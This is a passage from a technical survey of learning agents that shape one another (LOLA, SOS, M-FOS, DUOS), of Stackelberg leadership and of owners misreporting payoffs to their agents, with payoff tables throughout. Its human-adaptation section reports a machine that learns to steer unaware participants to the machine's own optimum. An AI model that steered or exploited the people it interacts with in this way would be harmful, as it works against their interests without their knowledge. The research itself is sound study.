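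The construction avoids Nachbar's theorem by breaking the condition on deterministic strategies. With all the programs in a numbered list, a strategy can query the oracle at round t for what program t would do and then do the opposite. Every deterministic program in the class is on the list, so in at least one round it takes an action that this strategy would never take. None of them can therefore substitute for the strategy as Nachbar's condition requires. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because payoffs here must be computable, and there are too few computable numbers to fill a continuous range. The oracle also has enough freedom in completing the probabilities of programs that never halt to make the values of two actions exactly equal.

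No ordinary program can run these agents exactly. Their behaviour is limit-computable, so a program can approximate it ever more closely, but there is no general way to compute how close any approximation is. The shared oracle is a bigger problem for rivals. It selects one consistent set of mutual predictions and gives it to every player. Wyeth and colleagues say it is hard to see how to justify the assumption that all players have the same oracle. Two players with different oracles might be no better off than two COLA owners with different solutions.

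### When one's own choice is evidence

Wyeth and colleagues' players believe that the others chose their strategies independently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner with beliefs about all computable environments. AIXI treats its own policy as outside the world it predicts. An embedded Bayesian agent instead holds beliefs about universes that contain the agent itself, the other agents and the way all of them learn. It predicts its own future actions along with its observations, so its choice can be evidence about what others will do.

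Suppose two agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs −1, −2, −3 and 0 from the earlier examples. If an agent thinks that the other will make the same choice with probability q, it expects −3 + 2q from cooperating and −2q from defecting. Cooperation is better when q is above ¾. For two identical copies q is 1, so they cooperate. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about. It treats the other's choice as fixed, so it recommends defecting. Philosophers have long disputed which theory is right, and the case for cooperation here depends on the evidential view.

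Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibria for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of the others. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is a best response given how similar the agents actually are, which a Nash equilibrium does not take into account. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria.

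That guarantee still allows mistaken beliefs about similarity. Two agents might each expect the other to match their choice with probability 0.9, and both cooperate in every round. Their observations remain consistent with their beliefs, but neither learns whether the other would match a defection. If one would in fact cooperate regardless, the other could earn 0 instead of −1 by defecting. Cooperating is optimal given each agent's beliefs, but it would not be optimal for the second agent if it knew the truth.

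To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles, together with a prior that weights universes with shorter descriptions more heavily. A universe with two agents that share code has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior favours similarity before play begins. The assumption of similarity may be close to the truth for copies of one base model, or for agents that arrived at the same solution separately. Agents that rival firms have built and trained differently may be much less alike, and in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, defection is the better choice once q falls below ¾.

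## Does choosing a learning rule turn into an arms race?

Rival firms are unlikely to deploy copies of the same agent. In the learning-rule game, each designer picks a rule based on what the other is likely to choose. Several papers include tables of payoffs between rules, which can serve as the payoff matrix. For each rule the rival might choose, the designer looks for the best reply, which is the rule with the highest payoff against it. Two rules form an equilibrium if each is the best reply to the other. The choice becomes an arms race if the best reply to each rule is a more aggressive one and the escalation leaves both designers worse off.

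### From naive learning to LOLA, and no further

Foerster and colleagues published such a table in 2017 for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.5. Each entry is the average payoff per round to the designer who picks the rule on the left.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
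| Second-order | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

LOLA earns more than naive learning against every opponent in the table, so no designer choosing among these rules should submit a naive learner. Switching to LOLA also helps the rival, whereas in an arms race one side's improvement would hurt the other. A naive learner earns −1.54 against LOLA but only −1.99 against another naive learner.

A LOLA agent facing another LOLA agent does not gain by moving one order higher. A second-order learner gets a payoff of −1.17 against LOLA, while another LOLA agent would get −1.04, even though only the second-order learner models its opponent correctly. The opponent's payoff also falls, from −1.04 to −1.14. Two LOLA agents are therefore in equilibrium.

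The payoff for two second-order learners is missing, so there could be a second equilibrium. If they earned more than −1.14 each, neither designer would want to switch back to LOLA unilaterally. If they earned less, LOLA would be the best reply to all three rules. Willi and colleagues later found that higher-order learners do badly in this game at a look-ahead rate of 1, which makes a low payoff more likely, but they used different settings. Either way, a designer whose rival uses LOLA has no reason to move to a higher-order rule.

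Foerster and colleagues also ran a round-robin tournament between LOLA and older algorithms, including Q-learning and a method that changes its learning rate depending on whether it is winning. LOLA had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies, so whether a designer would want to use it depends on the game.

### The Tandem game rewards escalation

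Hutter looked at the choice between LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), a gentler rule from Letcher and colleagues. At every step, SOS recalculates a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies LOLA's shaping term by it. The factor is as large as it can be without turning the update against the LookAhead direction, and it shrinks to zero near points where naive learners would stop. Hutter had each agent calculate its own factor, since rivals can't be expected to agree on a common one.

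In 100 runs of the Tandem game with all rates at 0.1, two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent. LOLA was the better choice against either one. Designers choosing between them therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and Hutter expects them to choose LOLA unless they can coordinate.

The LOLA rider exploits the SOS rider because their rules come to rest at different values of x + y. An SOS rider stops adjusting its force only when x + y = 1, and a LOLA rider only when x + y = 1.3125, so the two together never stop. Their sum settles near 1.19, after which the LOLA rider raises its force by about 0.016 per step and the SOS rider lowers its own by the same amount. Each step moves about 0.03 of payoff from the SOS rider to the LOLA rider, for as long as they keep learning. By comparison, two LOLA riders end with about −0.41 each, and two SOS riders average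 0.

If the designers can also set the look-ahead rate, the escalation continues. The sum at which a LOLA rider is willing to stop rises from 1.31 at a rate of 0.1 to 2.11 at 0.2, and grows without limit as the rate approaches ½. When two LOLA riders have different rates, the one with the higher rate keeps pushing while the other keeps yielding. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the rider with the higher rate gains about 0.07 per step and the other loses. For any rival rate below ½, a slightly higher rate does better in the long run, so no pair of rates below ½ is an equilibrium. Yet when both riders use the same rate, they do worse as that rate rises.

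This is a full arms race, but only if riders can pedal with unlimited force. It also has a ceiling at exactly ½, where a rider pushes at a constant pace whatever happens. A rival then loses less by giving way than by doing the same.

### Look-ahead rates in the prisoner's dilemma

Hutter ran a similar comparison with the transparent agents described earlier, which can simulate each other before choosing a move in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 30 and mutual defection gives each 10. All agents used LOLA with a real learning rate of 1 and differed only in their look-ahead rates. The entries are payoffs to the agent on the left after 1,000 learning steps, averaged over 100 experiments.

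| Own rate | Rival at 1 | Rival at 3 | Rival at 10 | Rival at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.80 | 29.55 | 29.50 | 29.71 |
| 3 | 29.37 | 29.79 | 29.08 | 29.58 |
| 10 | 29.41 | 28.70 | 28.98 | 27.59 |
| 30 | 29.14 | 29.59 | 27.99 | 23.89 |

A rate of 3 is the best reply to itself and comes within half a point of the best in every other column. Hutter calls it close to dominant. Most of the differences are smaller than the error bars, which range from about 0.4 to 1.6. (On the raw averages, 1 against 10 is an equilibrium too, but one of its margins is only 0.04.)

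The clearest result is in the bottom right corner, where two agents at 30 earn 23.89 each and either designer could get 29.71 by dropping to 1, so the incentive is to de-escalate. A designer who set the rate far below 1 would also lose, since Hutter found that such agents behave like naive learners and defect against each other. Cooperation was almost certain when both rates were about three times the real learning rate, and became less reliable at higher rates. Hutter attributes this to the long look-ahead, which extends the rival's current direction of learning well past the point where the rival would have changed course.

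The Tandem game probably gives the opposite result because the rivals respond differently to pressure. An SOS rider gives way when pushed, so an agent gains more by pushing harder. Agents that have learned to copy a simulated defection don't give way, and an agent gains nothing more from them by looking further ahead. In chicken, by contrast, an agent with a rate of 3 can exploit agents with lower or higher rates.

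### Owners who mislead their own agents

An owner who can't change the learning rule may still be able to change what they tell the agent. Kolumbus and Nisan study this for agents that minimise regret, which means they do about as well in the long run as if they had always played the best single action. In the two-firm market from the opening section, one owner gained by understating its true cost of ½ while the rival's owner was truthful. But the rival's owner can misreport too, and in equilibrium both report ⅖. The table gives the profit of the owner on the left.

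| | Rival reports ½ (true) | Rival reports ⅖ |
|---|---|---|
| Report ½ (true) | 0.0278 | 0.0178 |
| Report ⅖ | 0.0311 | 0.0200 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each owner gains by understating its cost, whatever the other does. When both understate, each produces 1/5 instead of 1/6, and each owner's profit falls by 28%, to 1/50.

The lies don't keep growing, however. If the rival reports a cost of x, the best report is (2 − x)/4. The best reply to the truth is 0.375, the best reply to that is about 0.406, and the next is about 0.398. When one owner understates its cost by more, the other does best to understate by less, and each adjustment is a quarter the size of the last. But a firm with low enough true costs can understate them so far that its rival stops producing, and the firm then earns more than it would have by telling the truth.

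In other games, misreporting can be harmless or even useful to both sides. Kolumbus and Nisan give a variant of matching pennies in which truthful owners earn 1/5 and 1/3. Either owner can gain by misreporting while the other stays truthful, but once both have adjusted to each other's reports, they earn 1/5 and 1/3 again. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in a class of two-action games with opposed interests.

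In another of their examples, one owner has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the other side does. An agent given the true payoffs always learns to play it, and the rival's agent adapts to that. But the owner may prefer the rival's response to a different action, and can get its own agent to play that action most of the time by exaggerating the action's payoff. This raises the owner's true payoff from 2 to nearly 3 once the rival has also misreported, and the rival also ends up better off.

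Owners might also let their agents pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) analyses a game in which each owner decides in advance what its agent will pay for each outcome. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each owner 1/3. If owner 1's agent pays slightly more than 1/3 whenever agent 2 cooperates, agent 2 learns to cooperate while agent 1 keeps defecting. Owner 1 then gets almost 5/3 and owner 2 slightly more than 1/3.

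Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in two-player games, equilibrium payments never leave either owner worse off than having no payments. Owners do have a reason to adopt payments, because refusing to pay is usually unstable. They may still disagree over who should pay. The prisoner's dilemma example has a second equilibrium with the roles reversed, and each owner prefers the one in which its own agent pays. Payments can, however, hurt a third party. In second-price auctions, bidders' agents that pay each other can keep almost all the value and leave the auctioneer with close to nothing.

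### A tournament of nine rules

In 2026, Lee and colleagues compared a much larger set of rules, including DUOS, an update rule they discovered by training a network. SHAPER is a simplified M-FOS that, as *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* explains, puts the whole shaper into one recurrent network. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM are versions of LOLA and POLA that infer the rival's strategy from its moves. Reciprocator adds a reward tied to its opponent's returns. COALA-PG is a reconstruction of the learning-aware policy gradient of Meulemans and colleagues. The comparison also included a naive learner and two versions of M-FOS, one of which (M-FOS-H) uses past moves instead of the rival's strategy.

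Each pair played 50 matches of a 20-round iterated prisoner's dilemma, with learning between matches. Mutual cooperation scored 3 and mutual defection 1. Lee and colleagues ranked the rules by average score, but the designers' game depends on the best entry in each column of their results.

| Rival's rule | Best reply | Payoff of the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | DUOS | 3.96 |
| LOLA-OM | Naive | 2.60 |
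| POLA-OM | SHAPER | 1.61 |
| M-FOS | DUOS | 1.73 |
| M-FOS-H | Naive or DUOS | 1.83 |
| SHAPER | DUOS | 1.93 |
| COALA-PG | Naive | 1.93 |
| Reciprocator | LOLA-OM | 2.72 |
| DUOS | DUOS | 2.93 |

The paper gives most self-play scores only on a normalised scale, but it gives two on both scales, which is enough to convert the rest. All the rules other than DUOS earn between about 1 and 2.2 against themselves, so none is its own best reply. A pair of DUOS agents is therefore the only equilibrium, apart from any in which designers randomise between rules. Every chain of best replies ends at that pair. For example, the chain that starts from Reciprocator goes to LOLA-OM, then the naive learner, then DUOS.

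The best reply to a learning rule isn't always a more sophisticated one. Against LOLA-OM, the best reply is a naive learner, which earns 2.60 while LOLA-OM earns 2.90. Being shaped by LOLA-OM is better than trying to shape it back, since two LOLA-OM agents earn only about 1.8 each. This reverses the ranking in the 2017 table. The conditions differ in at least one important way: LOLA-OM has to infer its rival's strategy from short matches, while the naive learner is given it exactly.

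DUOS had some advantages in the tournament. Self-play made up 40% of its training, with each copy credited for the average of both payoffs, whereas the M-FOS and SHAPER entries trained only against naive learners. Lee and colleagues left out a version of M-FOS trained partly against itself, which scored 2.99 in self-play and might form a second equilibrium. They also left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment because they couldn't reliably reproduce the published results.

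The other games give different answers:

- In matching pennies, DUOS lost to no other entrant, which is enough to make a pair of DUOS agents an equilibrium in a zero-sum game.
- In the stag hunt, two DUOS agents earn 3.79 each and are in equilibrium, but so are M-FOS and SHAPER, which earn 3.97 each against each other. The designers' problem there is to coordinate on the better pair.
- In chicken, one equilibrium pairs SHAPER, which earns 3.92, with a naive learner, which earns 0.98. Each designer would rather own the SHAPER agent.

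The Coin Game, the only one of the five with a large number of states, comes closest to an arms race. Against every rival, SHAPER earns more than any other entrant does. With scores converted as before, two SHAPER agents earn about −0.22 per step each, the lowest self-play score of any entrant, but a designer facing SHAPER would do even worse with another rule (−0.30 at best). Two DUOS agents earn 0.014 each. A designer facing DUOS could earn 0.127 by switching to SHAPER, which would reduce the DUOS agent's score to −0.373. The choice between these two rules is a prisoner's dilemma, like the choice between SOS and LOLA in the Tandem game. The evidence is more limited than in the matrix games, with three training seeds per learned rule, and DUOS had in effect learned to be an ordinary reinforcement learner here.

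The results from Piche and colleagues described earlier allow a further comparison, between language models. In Trust-and-Split, Advantage Alignment is the best reply to itself, but greedy play is also the best reply to greedy play, by 27.5 to 26.2. An owner surrounded by greedy agents would therefore lose slightly by being the first to switch to Advantage Alignment. These agents had finished training before they met, so the comparison covers the strategies that the rules produced, but not any shaping that would occur if both sides kept learning.

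### Exploiters found by search

A payoff table compares only the learning rules entered in it, so it can't show that no other rule would do better. In the 2017 paper, Foerster and colleagues tried only gradient-based methods of exploiting LOLA and left open whether a global search would succeed. They expected it to, unless LOLA was itself an equilibrium. Hutter's tables have the same limitation, as they cover only four look-ahead rates and two algorithms, in games where every agent knows both payoff functions.

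Lee and colleagues built a search of this kind into the training of DUOS. In each of six rounds, they froze the current rule, trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it, and then trained the rule further against a mixture that included these exploiters. The exploiters could see the strategy DUOS was about to use. In matching pennies, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this training cut the amount a fresh exploiter could gain from 0.376 to 0.144 and moved DUOS from fourth place to second. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the players can cooperate, its tournament score barely changed, from 2.16 to 2.18.

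An agent that exploits LOLA appeared in 2022, in the genetic-algorithm version of M-FOS. It earned −0.73 against LOLA, where another LOLA agent earned −1.09, so the equilibrium in the 2017 table no longer holds once this M-FOS is an option. M-FOS doesn't always exploit LOLA, though. The version that Lee and colleagues trained against naive learners earned 1.66 against LOLA-OM, which earned 1.53, so both ended up nearer to mutual defection than to cooperation.

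A designer who expected the 2022 exploiter could simply use an agent that always defects. That agent gets 0 or −2 in every round of the game, so it averages at least −2, which is better than the −2.09 that LOLA earned against M-FOS. The exploiter can't average more than −2 against it. The best defence might then be an agent that doesn't learn, and both owners would be back at the payoff that naive learners reach without shaping.

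## What happens when every learner tries to lead?

An agent can gain an advantage by not learning, because its rival then does all the adapting. Economists have studied a similar advantage since 1934, when Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed markets in which one firm, the leader, fixes its output first and the other, the follower, adjusts to it. In many such markets, leading is more profitable than following, unless both firms try to lead.

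### Two leaders in one market

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If firm 2 takes firm 1's output q₁ as given, its most profitable output is (12 − q₁)/2. When both firms reason this way, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. This is the market's Nash equilibrium, often called the Cournot outcome.

If firm 1 instead chooses first, it knows that firm 2 will produce (12 − q₁)/2. Firm 1's profit is then q₁(12 − q₁)/2, which is highest at q₁ = 6. Firm 2 produces 3, the price is 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. This works only if firm 1 cannot change its output afterward. With firm 2 producing 3, firm 1 would earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5, and if firm 2 expected that cut, it would produce more than 3.

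If both firms produce the leader's 6, the price is 0 and neither earns anything. In the table, "follow" means waiting to see what the other firm does. If both wait, they choose at the same time. Firm 1's profit comes first.

| | Firm 2 leads | Firm 2 follows |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 leads | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| Firm 1 follows | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

This is a game of chicken in which leading corresponds to driving straight on. A firm earns more by leading against a follower (18 rather than 16) and by following against a leader (9 rather than 0). There is also an equilibrium in which each firm leads with probability 2/11. Both firms then lead at once about 3% of the time, and each earns 14.7 on average, less than the 16 it would earn if both followed.

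When firms compete on price, they have no reason to fight over the lead. Suppose that each firm sells 4 units, minus its own price, plus its rival's price, again at no cost. If they choose prices at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 16. A leader charges 6, because it knows that the follower will then raise its own price to 5. The leader earns 18, as in the output game, but the follower undercuts it and earns 25. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to lead, but if both try to lead and charge 6, they still earn 24 each. A price leader gains because its rival raises its price too, whereas a leader in the output game gains because its rival cuts output.

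### Who comes to lead

Von Stackelberg thought that theory could not in general predict which firm would win the lead. In 1990 the economists Hamilton and Slutsky made the timing part of the game. Each firm can commit to an output in the first period or wait until the second, when it will see any output that its rival has committed to. The game has three equilibria in pure strategies (those without randomising): firm 1 leads, firm 2 leads, or both commit to 4 at once. The last is fragile, because a firm that waits earns at least as much as it would by committing to 4, whatever its rival does, and sometimes more, which leaves the two equilibria with opposite leaders.

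Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, selected the leader by comparing how much risk each firm takes by committing. Using the tracing procedure that later inspired the training schedule for M-FOS, they found that the firm with lower costs leads. The four-outcome table helps illustrate why. If firm 1 has a cost of 1 per unit and firm 2 still has none, firm 2 gains by leading if it believes the chance that firm 1 will also lead is below 20.7%. For firm 1, the limit is 15.5%. Uncertainty about how much a rival would commit to produce makes waiting more attractive to either firm. If the firms have equal costs, this method does not determine which one leads.

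Costs also determine which firm leads in price competition. Both firms would rather follow, but van Damme and Hurkens (1998) found in *Endogenous price leadership* that the low-cost firm leads because waiting is riskier for it.

The outcome depends on what a firm commits to. In another of Hamilton and Slutsky's games, the firms first announce when they will produce and then choose how much. Announcing the first period now earns more whatever the rival does, 18 rather than 16 if the rival is late and 16 rather than 9 if the rival is early. Both firms announce the first period, see that they are moving together, and produce 4 each. The crash at zero happens only if each firm fixes its output without knowing that the other is doing the same. *Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium* (1999) studies firms that choose when to move, under much weaker assumptions about demand and costs, and largely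 confirms that simultaneous play predominates when they compete in quantities.

People don't follow these predictions closely. In the experiment in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, a substantial share of subjects announced the second period, although theory predicts that everyone will choose the first. When subjects commit directly to outputs, leader-follower outcomes are rare, partly because followers learn to punish leaders who take too much. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) offer another explanation in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*. In their model, players differ in how many steps ahead they reason, much like learners of different orders. For realistic numbers of steps, the model has no leader-follower equilibrium. Some players do commit early, but to an output between the simultaneous output and the leader's (4 and 6 in the example).

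### What the follower has to see

Leadership works only if the follower responds to what the leader actually does. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even slight noise in the follower's view of the first move can eliminate the leader's advantage. Suppose firm 2 is certain that firm 1 will produce 6, and sees a report of firm 1's output that is occasionally wrong. If the report says 4.5, firm 2 will assume the report is wrong and still produce 3. Firm 1 can therefore profit by cutting its output to 4.5, so firm 2 was unreasonable to expect 6. The only output firm 2 can expect without giving firm 1 a reason to deviate is 4, which leaves firm 1 with no advantage from moving first.

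In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. With randomisation, his game always has an equilibrium close to the leader-follower outcome when the noise is small. Firm 2 then isn't certain in advance what firm 1 will do, so it has a reason to use the report. A laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

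The objection is probably weaker when the followers are learning agents. A naive learner has no fixed expectation that could lead it to dismiss what it observes as error. It adjusts to the play it experiences, and the errors in its observations average out over many rounds.

Leading can also hurt a player when its actions reveal what it knows. In Gal-Or (1987), *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, the leader's output reveals its private information about demand. The leader produces less to try to make demand look weak, but the follower usually works out the truth anyway, and over a wide range of conditions the follower ends up better off.

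### A LOLA agent is a leader without a follower

A first-order shaper solves a small-scale version of the leader's problem. It chooses its step by predicting how a naive counterpart would react, although it has no guarantee of moving first. In the duopoly, a naive firm 2 changes its output by α(12 − q₁ − 2q₂). When α = ½, this step takes firm 2 all the way to its best reply, so exact LOLA maximises the same profit function as a Stackelberg leader. The LOLA firm therefore moves towards an output of 6, whatever its rival is producing.

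The table applies exact LOLA to the same market at several look-ahead rates and gives the profits where learning stops.

| Look-ahead rate α | LOLA firm against naive firm | Two LOLA firms, each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 16.0, 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | 16.5, 14.9 | 15.3 |
| 0.25 | 17.3, 13.0 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 18.0, 9.0 | 0 |

As α rises, a single LOLA firm approaches the leader's profit of 18, while two LOLA firms approach the crash. This is the same arrogance seen in the Tandem game. Firms that announce their timing can fall back on 4 each if they discover that both are early. LOLA has no such check, and adding orders of modelling brings the convergence problems described earlier.

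### The slower learner leads

Shapers can also become leaders without a formula for the other's learning, by updating less often. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* In strategic classification, a decision-maker scores people with a statistical model, and people change their behaviour to get better scores. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order of play depends on who updates faster, whereas earlier work had treated the decision-maker as the leader.

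If a company keeps the same spam filter for months, spammers have time to find the emails that best get past it. The company leads in this case, and it should choose the filter with that response in mind. If the company instead retrains the filter every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, any weakness in the current filter will soon be gone. Spammers then do best to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted, so they lead. Zrnic and colleagues call a decision-maker that updates more slowly than the people it scores "proactive", and one that updates faster "reactive".

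In their model, the faster side makes many updates after each update by the slower side. They proved that learning leads to the Stackelberg outcome, with the slower side as leader, when the gap in speed is large enough and the losses meet some conditions. The people being scored, like the owners' agents described earlier, need only minimise regret, calculated to include the other side's reactions.

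The decision-maker can benefit from following. In one of the paper's examples, a linear model predicts an outcome from people's features, and people can shift their features by up to B to raise their predicted score. The figures below are for a true effect of size 1 and B = 2, and they exclude error that no model could avoid.

| | Decision-maker's extra error | People's average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
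| Decision-maker leads | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| People lead | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the decision-maker leads, the model is already fixed, and people shift their features by their full budget of 2. When people lead, they anticipate that heavy manipulation will make the decision-maker give the features less weight, so they stop at 1, which leaves both sides better off. With a budget of 1 or less, the two orders of play give the same result. Zrnic and colleagues proved that both sides also weakly prefer people to lead in a logistic regression model, and confirmed it in simulations of 50,000 slow updates with 100 or 200 fast updates between consecutive slow ones.

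A slow agent leads only if it judges its actions by what they earn after the other agent has reacted. If both firms in the duopoly instead follow the plain gradient of their own profit, each stops at an output of 4, however different their speeds. In the simulations, the slow side tried small random changes to its strategy and measured the results, which included the other side's response. M-FOS gets its leverage over naive learners in much the same way.

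Zrnic and colleagues let only the decision-maker choose how fast it updates. If two rivals could both choose, and both wanted to lead, each would have a reason to update more slowly than the other.

### People who adapt to adaptive machines

Humans supply a test of these ideas with a learner that nobody programmed. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three online experiments with 20 different participants in each, using data collected in 2020. A participant moved a cursor to set a number h between −1 and 1 and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on h and on a number m that a machine controlled and the participant couldn't see. The machine had a cost of its own,

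½m² − hm + h²

so its best reply was to set m equal to h. The researchers chose the two cost functions to give each theory of the outcome a different end point. The costs in the table follow from those functions.

| End point | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
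| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment the machine followed the gradient of its own cost at one of seven rates, from 0 to 1. Each participant played two 40-second trials at each rate, in random order. At a rate of 0 the machine held m at −0.2, and play settled around the Nash equilibrium. At a rate of 1 it matched h almost instantly, and play settled where theory predicts it will if the human leads. In both cases the participants' median actions differed significantly from the other end point but not from the predicted one. The faster machine left people better off and itself no worse off. If people had followed a plain gradient, the machine's speed would not have changed where play settled. They evidently judged their moves by how the bar looked after the machine had responded.

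In the second experiment, the machine used a fixed rule for responding to h throughout each 20-second trial. It measured how people adapted when it shifted the rule by a constant, then chose the best rule given that response, and repeated this ten times. Play moved towards consistent conjectures, though the change was statistically significant only in the slopes of the rules, not in the actions. The machine learned to predict people accurately, which helped the human but left the machine with more than twice the loss it had as a follower.

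The machine did far better in the third experiment. It tried two slopes for its response rule, compared its own cost after people had adapted to each, and moved the slope in the direction that lowered its cost. Over ten such rounds, play shifted to the machine's optimum. In theory, this happens when the machine sets m to 5/11 of h, because a person who faces that rule and keeps the bar as short as possible will choose h = 0. The slopes the machine reached differed significantly from 5/11, but its final costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible. Chasnov and colleagues note that people could in principle respond by reasoning about rules too, but report seeing no sign of it.

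The participants had little opportunity or reason to resist. They couldn't see the machine's action, each trial lasted less than a minute, and they were paid $2 however well they did. Someone with money at stake who knew that a machine was steering them might well resist.

In a follow-up, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five adaptation rates in games where one or both sides controlled two numbers, with 30 participants per version. Slow machines again produced outcomes near the Nash equilibrium, and fast ones produced outcomes near human leadership. In one version, participants also saw a grid of shaded dots showing their cost at nearby positions. The grid pulled play back towards Nash, which left people worse off. This probably happened because the grid showed costs for the machine's current action, which gave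 people the slope that a naive learner would use but not how the machine would respond if they moved.

Two people adapting to each other seem to gain less from leadership. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), pairs played movement versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game, and most ended near Nash solutions. Individuals who played both sides, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions instead. The tasks differ from those with machines, so the comparison is only suggestive, but neither person in a pair had the machine's ability to keep a response rule fixed while the other adapted.

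### Refusing to learn

Against some learners, the strongest possible leader is an agent that never updates, which is the limit of updating slowly. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) considers an opponent with no swap regret, meaning that in hindsight it could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. Against such an opponent, no strategy earns appreciably more in the long run than always playing the best Stackelberg strategy, which may involve randomising. In almost every game without a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, at least one of two such learners would gain substantially by giving up learning and playing its best Stackelberg strategy instead.

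Many common algorithms give a weaker guarantee, and against them a strategy that changes over time can do better than any fixed one. Some of these algorithms favour the action with the highest average reward so far. They keep choosing that action for a while after its reward has fallen, so an opponent can gain by changing its behaviour at the right moment. M-FOS exploited naive learners in a similar way.

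An agent that tries to lead by fixing its strategy must also know which strategy to fix. The best choice depends on how the other side will respond, and so on payoffs that the agent may not know and would first have to learn about. Brown and colleagues show that it can discover its best fixed strategy by playing against a learner, but the time needed depends on the learner's algorithm. They describe a game in which the number of rounds needed grows only moderately with the number of actions when the opponent has no swap regret, but exponentially when the opponent is a learner that chooses actions by their average past payoffs.

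A fixed choice may become outdated. If demand in the duopoly falls so that the price is 8 minus total output, a firm still producing 6 earns 6, less than the 7.1 it would have earned as an ordinary learner.

Fixing a single action can also be the wrong kind of commitment. Tit-for-tat and extortion work in the prisoner's dilemma because they fix how a player responds to its opponent. A fixed response can also earn more than a fixed action in the duopoly. Suppose firm 1 commits to producing five times whatever firm 2 produces. Firm 2's profit is then q₂(12 − 6q₂), so its best output is 1. Firm 1 produces 5 and earns 30, compared with 18 for an ordinary leader, while firm 2 earns 6.

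That commitment works only if firm 2 notices how firm 1 responds. If firm 2 follows its plain gradient, it treats firm 1's output as given and settles at an output of about 1.7. Firm 1 must then produce about 8.6 and earns 14.7, less than the 16 it would have made without trying to lead. The threat therefore helps firm 1 only against a follower that anticipates its response, whereas a LOLA agent needs a counterpart that follows its plain gradient.

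Either kind of commitment fails if the rival makes the same one. Two firms that each commit to producing 6 earn nothing, though either could earn 9 by cutting its output. If each firm commits to producing five times what the other does, they can both keep their commitments only by producing nothing.

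## What counts as an equilibrium among agents that learn about one another?

Learning rules can lead firms to equilibrium outputs without being in equilibrium themselves. In the market where the price is 12 minus total output, two naive firms settle at the Nash equilibrium of 4 each. But an owner who replaced its learner with an agent that always produces 6 would earn 18 instead of 16, because the rival's learner would cut its output to 3.

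In a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, neither player can gain by changing their action while the other's action stays fixed. In the learning-rule game, each owner chooses a rule that determines what their agent does after every possible history. An equilibrium between owners therefore requires that neither can gain by changing their rule, given how the other agent's behavior would change in response. Correct forecasts don't guarantee such an equilibrium either, since the owner of one of two consistent COLA agents might still earn more with a different rule.

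### One rule tested against every other

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for good. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note that two players using it are in equilibrium if they care enough about later rounds. With the payoffs used so far (−1 each for cooperating, −2 each for defecting, 0 and −3 if only one defects), each player must give a round at least half the weight of the round before it.

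Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of each round relative to the one before. If both players follow the rule, each gets −1 in every round, which adds up to −1/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 0 in that round. After that it faces a permanent defector and can do no better than −2 per round, so its total is −2γ/(1 − γ). Defecting doesn't pay if

−1 ≥ −2γ, which means γ ≥ ½

Foerster and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96, at which cooperating yields a total of −25 and defecting yields −48. At 0.4, the totals are −1.67 and −1.33, so a player would defect.

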